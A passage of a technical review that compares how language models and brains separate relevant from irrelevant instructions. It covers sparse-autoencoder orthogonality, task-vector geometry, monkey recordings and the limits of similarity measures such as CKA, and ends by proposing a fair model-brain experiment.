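In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) varied orthogonality more directly, though with a different aim. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a first name.

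If two features are not orthogonal, changing one can alter the reading of the other. Miller and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much this leakage can distort the output of a simplified model with linear readouts. The part of the limit due to the intervention grows with the square of the change's size and with the average squared cosine between features.

They trained a dictionary of 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B with a penalty on the squared cosines. They then froze the dictionary, inserted the autoencoder halfway through the model so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems. They compared three penalty strengths with a version trained the same way but without the penalty, which makes this a fairer test of orthogonality than comparing ASIDE with ISE.

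Features were most aligned in the version without a penalty, and stronger penalties brought them closer to right angles. They can't all be at right angles to each other, because there are far more features than dimensions, and their average squared cosine can't fall much below the value for random directions. The penalty did not significantly change the model's accuracy on a standard set of school math problems.

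In one demonstration, the model had to calculate how many pages Mike writes in a year. Whenever the feature for "Mike" became active, the researchers replaced it with one for the prefix "aqua". The model then wrote about Aquaman but still calculated the right answer, 624. They repeated similar swaps with 12 features for first names and 3,960 problems, checking whether the model used the intended name and still reasoned correctly. They report that a stronger penalty made the interventions more isolated.

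This supports the idea that near-orthogonal directions make it easier to change one thing at a time. But a name and a calculation don't conflict as two instructions can, and Miller and colleagues did not test instructions. Their theory also assumes that the model reads each feature along the feature's own direction. Garg and colleagues show that a model can read along a different direction and so avoid interference between features that are far from orthogonal.

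### Separation that develops in training

Zverev et al. and Miller et al. imposed the separation themselves, so their results don't show that ordinary training would produce it. If anything, the comparison models suggest that it wouldn't, since the standard models had lower separation scores and the features trained without a penalty were less orthogonal. Role confusion in ordinary models also suggests this. But a model that benefits from added separation may already have had some. In the standard Llama model, for example, probes could distinguish instructions from data after several layers.

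Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) studied a case where separation developed without being imposed, in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained small transformers from scratch, so they knew exactly which tasks the training data contained and how often each appeared. In one experiment, each sequence consisted of rolls of a biased die, and the model had to predict the next roll without being told which die had been rolled. Three common dice produced 90% of the sequences, and a varying number of rare dice produced the rest.

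The model could recognise a common die, or it could handle an unfamiliar one by tracking how often each number came up. For each common die, Yan and colleagues computed a task vector, which is the average activation after many rolls of that die minus the average over all three common dice. Earlier in a sequence, the activation contained a mixture of these vectors, each weighted by roughly the probability of its die given the rolls so far. Changing the weights moved the model's predictions towards the corresponding mixture of dice, so these vectors influence the output.

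The task vectors for the three common dice are not orthogonal. Subtracting the shared average makes the vectors sum to zero, so three of equal length must lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The weights also sum to 1, so more weight on one die leaves less for the others. If a language model handled the JSON and prose instructions this way, its activations would contain its current estimate of which one is in force, rather than both instructions at full strength.

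Yan and colleagues found that recognising common tasks and working out unfamiliar ones relied on nearly orthogonal subspaces of a model's activations. They removed the subspace for common tasks and measured how much of the benefit of context the model lost. A loss above 100% means the model predicted worse than it would have without context. They then searched for a second subspace, at right angles to the first, that mattered for unfamiliar tasks, and intervened on it. They ran the same tests on sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous one (Markov chains) and on a linear regression problem.

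| Problem | First subspace altered: common tasks, unfamiliar tasks | Second subspace altered: common tasks, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211%, 12% | 4%, 96% |
| Markov chains | 132%, 13% | 2%, 100% |
| Linear regression | 84%, −1% | 3%, 85% |

This is a double dissociation, the kind of result that would show that two instructions are causally independent. Altering equally large random sets of directions lowered performance by only 2 to 3%. The two subspaces are orthogonal by construction, because the researchers looked for the second only among directions orthogonal to the first. When they altered a subspace, they subtracted more than the whole component along it, which reverses the signal instead of just removing it.

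Following the models through training gives better evidence that they learned the separation. At first, activations on unfamiliar tasks lay largely within the common tasks' subspace. They moved out of it when the training data included enough rare tasks, until the overlap fell to the level expected by chance, but stayed more closely aligned with it when rare tasks were few. So whether this kind of network separates common tasks from unfamiliar ones depends on its training data, and outsiders seldom know in detail what a commercial language model was trained on.

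In these experiments, each sequence came from a single task, so the model never had to follow one task while ignoring another in the same context. Task vectors also failed when Yan and colleagues hid a string of nested brackets among random symbols. No short summary of such a string is enough to predict the next bracket, and the model's activations encoded the whole sequence of brackets so far. A long system prompt with many conditions might be just as hard to summarise in one vector.

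Yan and colleagues found a similar geometry in existing pretrained language models. They gave 12 models, with up to 8 billion parameters, examples of word tasks such as translating English into French or giving an antonym. Activations on familiar tasks moved towards the matching task vector as examples accumulated, while activations on unnatural variants stayed nearly orthogonal to the familiar tasks' subspace. Gemma-3-4B was a partial exception. The researchers did not alter these models' activations, so it is unknown whether the double dissociation would hold in them.

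## Why findings in models and brains are hard to compare

Several groups have compared language models with brain data directly. Their results are hard to interpret, partly because neuroscientists still disagree about what the brain does with irrelevant information, even when they analyse the same recordings.

### Two readings of the same monkey recordings

*Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* (Langdon and Engel, 2025) reanalysed the recordings from the two monkeys that judged the colour or the motion of moving dots. The data cover 727 neurons in monkey A and 574 in monkey F. Earlier analyses had used regression to find the direction in neural activity that best tracked each feature. Along those directions, each feature was represented nearly as strongly when it was irrelevant as when it was relevant.

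Langdon and Engel argue that regression can find a direction that tracks a feature but plays no part in the decision. They instead fitted a circuit to neural activity from two monkeys, using eight nodes, two each for context, colour, motion and choice. The nodes could excite or inhibit one another, and the circuit had to reproduce the neural activity and make the right choices. Each node corresponds to a direction in the neural activity. Along the colour and motion directions, the irrelevant feature was clearly suppressed in both monkeys. In the fitted circuit, the context nodes inhibited the nodes for the irrelevant feature. When the researchers refitted the circuit without connections among the nodes, little suppression remained.

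Both results can be true of the same activity. Suppose motion adds (2, 1) to the activity when relevant and (0, 1) when irrelevant, and only the first number affects the choice. A researcher who measures the first number will find that irrelevant motion is completely suppressed, while one who measures the second will find motion equally strong in both contexts. Whether a researcher concludes that a brain suppresses irrelevant information may therefore depend on which direction they measure.

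The best evidence that Langdon and Engel's directions matter for behaviour comes from the monkeys' mistakes. When colour and motion pointed to opposite choices, the irrelevant feature was suppressed less on error trials than on correct ones, in both animals and both contexts. This is a correlation, and the researchers could not alter the monkeys' neural activity to test whether it was causal.

They could do so in an artificial network of 50 units that they had trained on the same task. A linear decoder could read the irrelevant motion at full strength, but pushing the network's activity along the decoder's direction hardly changed the network's choices. An equally large push along the fitted circuit's motion direction did change them. This comparison may be unfair, because a decoder can read a signal well even if its direction differs from the signal's. The same problem may explain why the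 probe barely steered Llama. It would have been useful to also test a push along the difference between the network's average activity for leftward and rightward motion.

The fitted circuit also accounts for only 11.0% of the variance in monkey A's activity and 7.0% in monkey F's. Langdon and Engel report that irrelevant motion was suppressed in monkey F, which requires a stronger response to relevant motion. This is hard to reconcile with the analysis by Flesch and colleagues, who found that this animal's neurons hardly responded to motion even when it was relevant.

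### Similarity scores that miss the angle

Most direct comparisons of models and brains use a score for overall similarity rather than estimating the angle between two pieces of task information. The score is usually one of these three.

- Representational similarity analysis, which Flesch and colleagues used to compare brain regions with idealised geometries, correlates the differences between pairs of stimuli in one system with those in the other.
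- A linear encoding model predicts the response of each voxel (a small block of brain tissue in a scan) or neuron as a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's activations. The researcher fits the weights on some stimuli, often with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression), and then correlates predicted with actual responses on other stimuli.
- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables, X and Y, which have one row per stimulus and one column per unit, with each column's mean subtracted. Its linear form is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It equals 1 if the tables differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale.

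Scores from similarity analysis, CKA and encoding models are popular because they don't require matching individual neurons with individual numbers in an activation. But similarity analysis and CKA give most weight to whatever varies most, which may not be the information under study. An encoding model's score doesn't depend on the angles in the activations, because the model's weights can stretch and skew the activations to fit the brain data.

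For example, suppose a model and a brain each process eight prompts. Each prompt has a relevant instruction (JSON or prose), an irrelevant instruction (JSON or prose) and one of two topics, in every combination. In the model, the relevant instruction moves the activation 1 unit either way along one axis, the irrelevant one moves it 1 unit either way along a second, and the topic moves it 3 units either way along a third. The brain is arranged the same way, except that its two instruction directions are only 60 degrees apart. Without noise, the scores would be as follows.

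| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Similarity analysis, using squared distances | 0.99 |
| Linear encoding model, without a penalty | 1.00 |
| CKA | 0.997 |
| Angle between the two instructions | 90° in the model, 60° in the brain |

Even if the brain represented both instructions along the same line, CKA would still be 0.99, because the score mostly reflects the topic. With only one topic, CKA for the 60-degree case falls to 0.89. Similarity scores are therefore more informative when the stimuli vary only in the features under study.

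Real comparisons have the same problem. In *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, Xiao, Du and Lin (2026) compared ten language models with fMRI scans of ten people solving 70 logic problems about nonsense words and made-up characters. Some problems were about category membership, and others were about orderings, such as who is slower than whom. In brain regions associated with deductive reasoning, encoding models reached about 76% of the noise ceiling across all the problems, but only about 27% within either type. The ceiling estimates the best achievable score from how well people's brain activity predicts other people's.

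An encoding model can do well overall just by telling category problems from ordering problems. Suppose a voxel's responses are 1 and 3 for two category problems and 7 and 9 for two ordering problems. Predictions of 3, 1, 9 and 7 reverse the order within each type but still correlate with the responses at 0.8. Xiao and colleagues explain the gap in much the same way. They found that both the models' activations and the scans partly separate the two types.

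The remaining 27% is well above the score of untrained models, so the models and brains seem to share something beyond the type of problem. But the ceiling for all the problems is only 0.257, so 76% of it corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.2. That supports a partial resemblance but provides no evidence about angles.

Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to give correct answers while making their activations predict the scans better. This raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on average compared with training on the answers alone. The scans therefore contain information that helps a model reason, but that information could help even if it is arranged differently in the model than in the brain.

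An overall score can also hide differences in how models and brains represent sentence structure. In one experiment, 30 people read 108 sentences in a 7-tesla MRI scanner. Across all pairs of sentences, similarity in language models correlated positively with similarity in the brain. Among sentences built from a shared vocabulary, where the cameraman and the director might swap roles, the models' average correlation with the brain's language regions was about −0.05. A method that explicitly labelled who did what to whom reached 0.07. This matters for competing instructions because a prompt in which the system asks for JSON and the user asks for prose has nearly the same words as one in which the requests are swapped.

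### Clean activations and noisy recordings

A researcher can read all 4,096 numbers in one of Llama-3.1-8B's activations without measurement noise. A brain recording covers a few hundred neurons, or voxels that each combine the activity of a very large number of neurons. The same stimulus also produces a different response each time, so researchers have to average over repeated trials, and some noise always remains.

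Noise pushes the angle between two estimated directions towards 90 degrees, so a model and a brain with the same geometry can appear to differ. Suppose the directions for two instructions are 60 degrees apart in both, which is a cosine of 0.5. The estimates of the model's directions are almost exact, but those of the brain's are so noisy that two independent estimates of the same direction have a cosine of only 0.2. The expected cosine between the two instructions' estimated directions in the brain is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or about 84 degrees, so the brain would seem to separate the instructions much better than the model.

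Pooling neurons into voxels can instead make the angle between two patterns look too small. Suppose four neurons respond to one instruction with (1, 0, 1, 0) and to another with (0, 1, 0, 1), which are orthogonal patterns. If one voxel averages the first two neurons and another averages the last two, both instructions produce (0.5, 0.5) and look identical in the scan. Real voxels are unlikely to cancel a difference so neatly, but a right angle between patterns of neural activity can still shrink or vanish in a scan. Noise and pooling can act together, so we can't say in general whether an angle measured with fMRI is too large or too small.

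The small networks that neuroscientists train on a single task are a poor guide to these problems. In Langdon and Engel's 50-unit networks, eight dimensions accounted for 97.9% of the variance, so nearly all the activity concerned the task. In the monkeys, the eight-node circuit accounted for about a tenth of the variance or less. A language model's activations are probably more like the monkeys' neural activity, since they also carry information about the topic, the grammar and much else. But researchers can average out that variation by running the model on thousands of prompts, which isn't practical with an animal.

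### Layers, tokens and brain time

A transformer's activations vary by layer and token position, while brain activity varies by region and time, and there is no agreed way to match them. Llama runs through all 32 layers for every token, so when it generates an answer, it computes layer 5 at the tenth token after layer 30 at the first. This makes it hard to match early layers with early brain activity and late layers with late activity, because it isn't clear whether late brain activity should correspond to layer 30 at the first token or layer 5 at the tenth.

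The findings depend on which layers, tokens, brain regions and time windows are compared. In the monkey recordings, Flesch and colleagues found both features early in the trial and mainly the relevant one later. A researcher who compares 32 layers and ten tokens with four brain regions and five time windows has 6,400 possible pairings, and some will match well by chance.

Ngo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Path to Intelligence*, matched a language model's activations to human brain activity by writing time into the prompt. In their human experiment, people with electrodes implanted in their brains pressed a button when a target changed colour, which happened either 500 or 1,500 milliseconds after it appeared. For the language model, each trial became a list of numbered 10-millisecond steps. The words "start", "cue" and "button" marked the events, and the other steps contained only a placeholder.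 The model received six example trials and had to continue a new one. The researchers could compare its activation at each step with brain activity at the corresponding moment.

The similarity (CKA) between the model's activations and the brain recordings was 0.39, while random noise scored 0.02 with the model and 0.07 with the brain. The resemblance is therefore more than chance, but random noise is a weak baseline because it contains no events. Any two signals that change when the cue appears and when the person presses the button will be somewhat similar, and the similarity peaked around the time of the response. A simple signal that only marked those events would have been a better control.

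Ngo and colleagues also trained a mapping from the model's activations to the recordings, which they describe as linear. But the part of the mapping shared by all participants is a neural network with several layers, which would normally be nonlinear, and they trained it without regularisation. Such a network can reshape the activations considerably, so a good fit wouldn't show that the model and the brain arrange information the same way. The results support a partly shared time course but don't settle whether the angles between representations are also shared.

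Timing is even coarser in fMRI, because blood flow responds slowly. *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (Oota, Pahwa and colleagues, 2025) used scans taken every 1.49 seconds and predicted each one from model activations at five delays, covering about 7.5 seconds. A person could read two conflicting instructions, choose between them and begin to answer in that time, so a scan would blur together the stages that the single-neuron recordings separate.

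### Different tasks

In Oota and colleagues' study, the models and the people also had very different tasks. The researchers gave video models 13 instructions about film clips, such as to write a caption, explain what was unusual or summarise the plot. The brain scans came from four people who had watched the films without any instructions. Video models trained to follow instructions predicted the scans about 9% better than models that received instructions without such training, and about 15% better than models that processed video and sound without any instructions. The instruction that produced the best predictions varied by brain region.

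These results can show which instructions lead a model to represent information that people also represent while watching a film, but they can't show how the brain separates instructions a person follows from those they don't, because the viewers had no instructions.

The brain studies of right-angled (orthogonal) representations mostly used well-practised perceptual rules, whereas language models get their rules in sentences. In *Investigating Task Modulation in Reading Through Large Language Models*, Ling and Fyshe (2026) describe a comparison they are preparing that would narrow this gap. They gave several language models the same sentences with prompts for six language tasks. Even in the final layers, the activations for different tasks shared more than 60% of their information, and probes could still decode features that the current task didn't need.

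When Ling and Fyshe replaced the written instructions with prompts optimised for each task, the probes could decode less of the irrelevant information. How much of it a model retains may therefore depend on how strongly the prompt specifies the task. They plan to apply a similar method to people but report no human data yet. The irrelevant information they studied also consists of features of the sentence, not competing instructions.

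Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, used a task closer to the monkeys'. Each prompt stated whether there was a link from A to B, from B to C, and directly from A to C. One instruction asked whether there was a path from A to C through B, and the other asked whether there was a direct link from A to C. If A links to B and B links to C, but A does not link directly to C, the answer is "true" to the first question and "false" to the second. They liken such cases to trials in human experiments where two rules favour opposite choices for the same stimulus.

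In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, changing the activations for one fact affected the answer more when that fact was relevant. In a simpler version of the task, the instruction asked about a single link. The researchers altered an early activation to make the model answer about a different link, without changing the written instruction. The same attention heads then responded to different facts and had different effects on later parts of the model. This fits Langdon and Engel's view that researchers should study how representations affect one another as well as where they lie. But each prompt contained only one instruction, so only the facts competed. The study also included no brain recordings, although people could easily do the same task in a scanner.

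### Remembering a rule and rereading it

A monkey that saw a cue before the dots appeared has to remember the rule until it answers, whereas a language model can attend to its instructions again at every token. This difference affects the closest behavioural match among these studies, *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026).

In one study, people and language models played the same game. On each trial, the player sees one of four nonsense words, such as "baf", and answers "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $25 or $5, depending on the word, and a wrong one earns nothing. Occasionally, without warning, the correct answer switches for all four words. A player who works this out after one mistake can immediately answer correctly for the other three words, while a player who learns word by word has to relearn each one.

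The analysis included 41 people and 11 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Zeng and Wang recorded the models' activations but did not record brain activity. They compared the models with published findings from a separate, similarly designed experiment on neurons in the human hippocampus, a region important for memory.

The models inferred the switch in 16.2% of sessions, less often than people did. In those sessions, their representation of the current rule generalized better across words. A classifier trained to identify the rule from trials with some of the words was 85.0% accurate on trials with other words, compared with 75.4% in sessions without inference. The hippocampal study also found a more general representation of the rule when people made the inference.

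Before the next word appeared, a general representation of the rule was present in the human hippocampus mainly in sessions with inference, whereas in the models the rule could be decoded with about 90% accuracy even in sessions without inference. Zeng and Wang suggest that this is because the prompt contains the full history of the game. According to their methods section, that history also listed the correct answer to every past trial, whatever the model had chosen. A person who answered wrongly saw only that the answer had earned nothing.

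The same difference would affect a comparison of competing instructions. If the JSON instruction is hard to decode from the model's last token, the model may still be able to retrieve it from the system prompt. But once an instruction has disappeared from the screen, a person whose brain activity no longer contains it has forgotten it.

Zeng and Wang describe the models' representations as orthogonal, but their main measures test only whether a classifier trained on some conditions works on others, and whether the change from one rule to the other points in the same direction in different conditions. If the four combinations of two words and two rules form the corners of a parallelogram, they get a perfect score for parallelism whether or not those corners are right angles. The axes in the study's three-dimensional plots are at right angles because the researchers constructed them that way.

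For the main analysis, the researchers joined the activations from every layer except the first and last into one long vector and scaled it to a standard length. Joining layers can hide an overlap that occurs in only one of them. If two directions coincide in one layer, where each has length 1, and are orthogonal in another, where each has length 3, their cosine after joining is 0.1. The researchers also analysed the lower, middle and higher layers separately and found the clearest effects in the higher ones, so their conclusion doesn't rest on the joined vector alone. But the scaling removes differences in overall strength, which would matter in a test of suppression.

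A further experiment gives some causal evidence. Zeng and Wang trained the models only to make the directions for the rule, the response and the outcome more consistent across conditions, and the share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. The change in geometry may have caused this improvement, but the training labels identified the current rule, so the training may also have taught the models to keep track of it. Even if the geometry was the cause, the result would link inference to consistent directions but would not show whether models keep two rules at right angles.

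### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies gave people and language models the same competing instructions. An experiment could do so by showing two short questions about an animal, such as whether it can fly and whether it is larger than a dog, with an instruction to answer one of them. For a sparrow, the answers are yes and no. The researcher would vary which question applies and which comes first, and would use many different questions so that neither people nor models could rely on a practised rule.

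People and the model should also have the same access to the instructions. The researcher could let people see both questions until they answer. Alternatively, the researcher could hide the questions from people before the animal's name appears and stop the model's later tokens from attending to them. Blocking attention puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, though, so running both versions would be safer.

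To compare a model with a brain, a researcher should make the model's data as limited as the brain data. For a comparison with single neurons, the researcher would select a few hundred numbers from each activation and use the same number of trials as the brain study. For a comparison with fMRI, they would average groups of numbers to imitate voxels. In both cases, they would add noise until repeated estimates of a direction agreed no better than they do in the brain. If an angle of 60 degrees in the full activations becomes 84 degrees in the reduced data, a brain measurement of 84 degrees is no evidence that the brain separates the questions better than the model does.

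Researchers should use the same estimation method on both systems. As the monkey recordings show, a regression analysis of the brain and a fitted circuit in the model could disagree even if the systems worked identically. Running both methods on both systems would reveal any disagreement between the methods. Researchers should also use one half of the data to choose the layers, tokens, brain regions and time windows, and the other half to measure the angles.

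Finally, the analysis needs trials on which people and models answer the wrong question. Zeng and Wang discarded incorrect trials before analysing the geometry, so they couldn't check whether it broke down when a model failed. Models such as Llama often follow the wrong instruction, but people may make so few mistakes that the researcher has to set a short time limit or make the rule less clear. If the irrelevant question's signal were stronger on error trials in both systems, along the direction that affects the answer, that would be better evidence of a shared mechanism than a right angle in both. It would connect the geometry to behaviour, and unrelated directions are usually close to right angles anyway.
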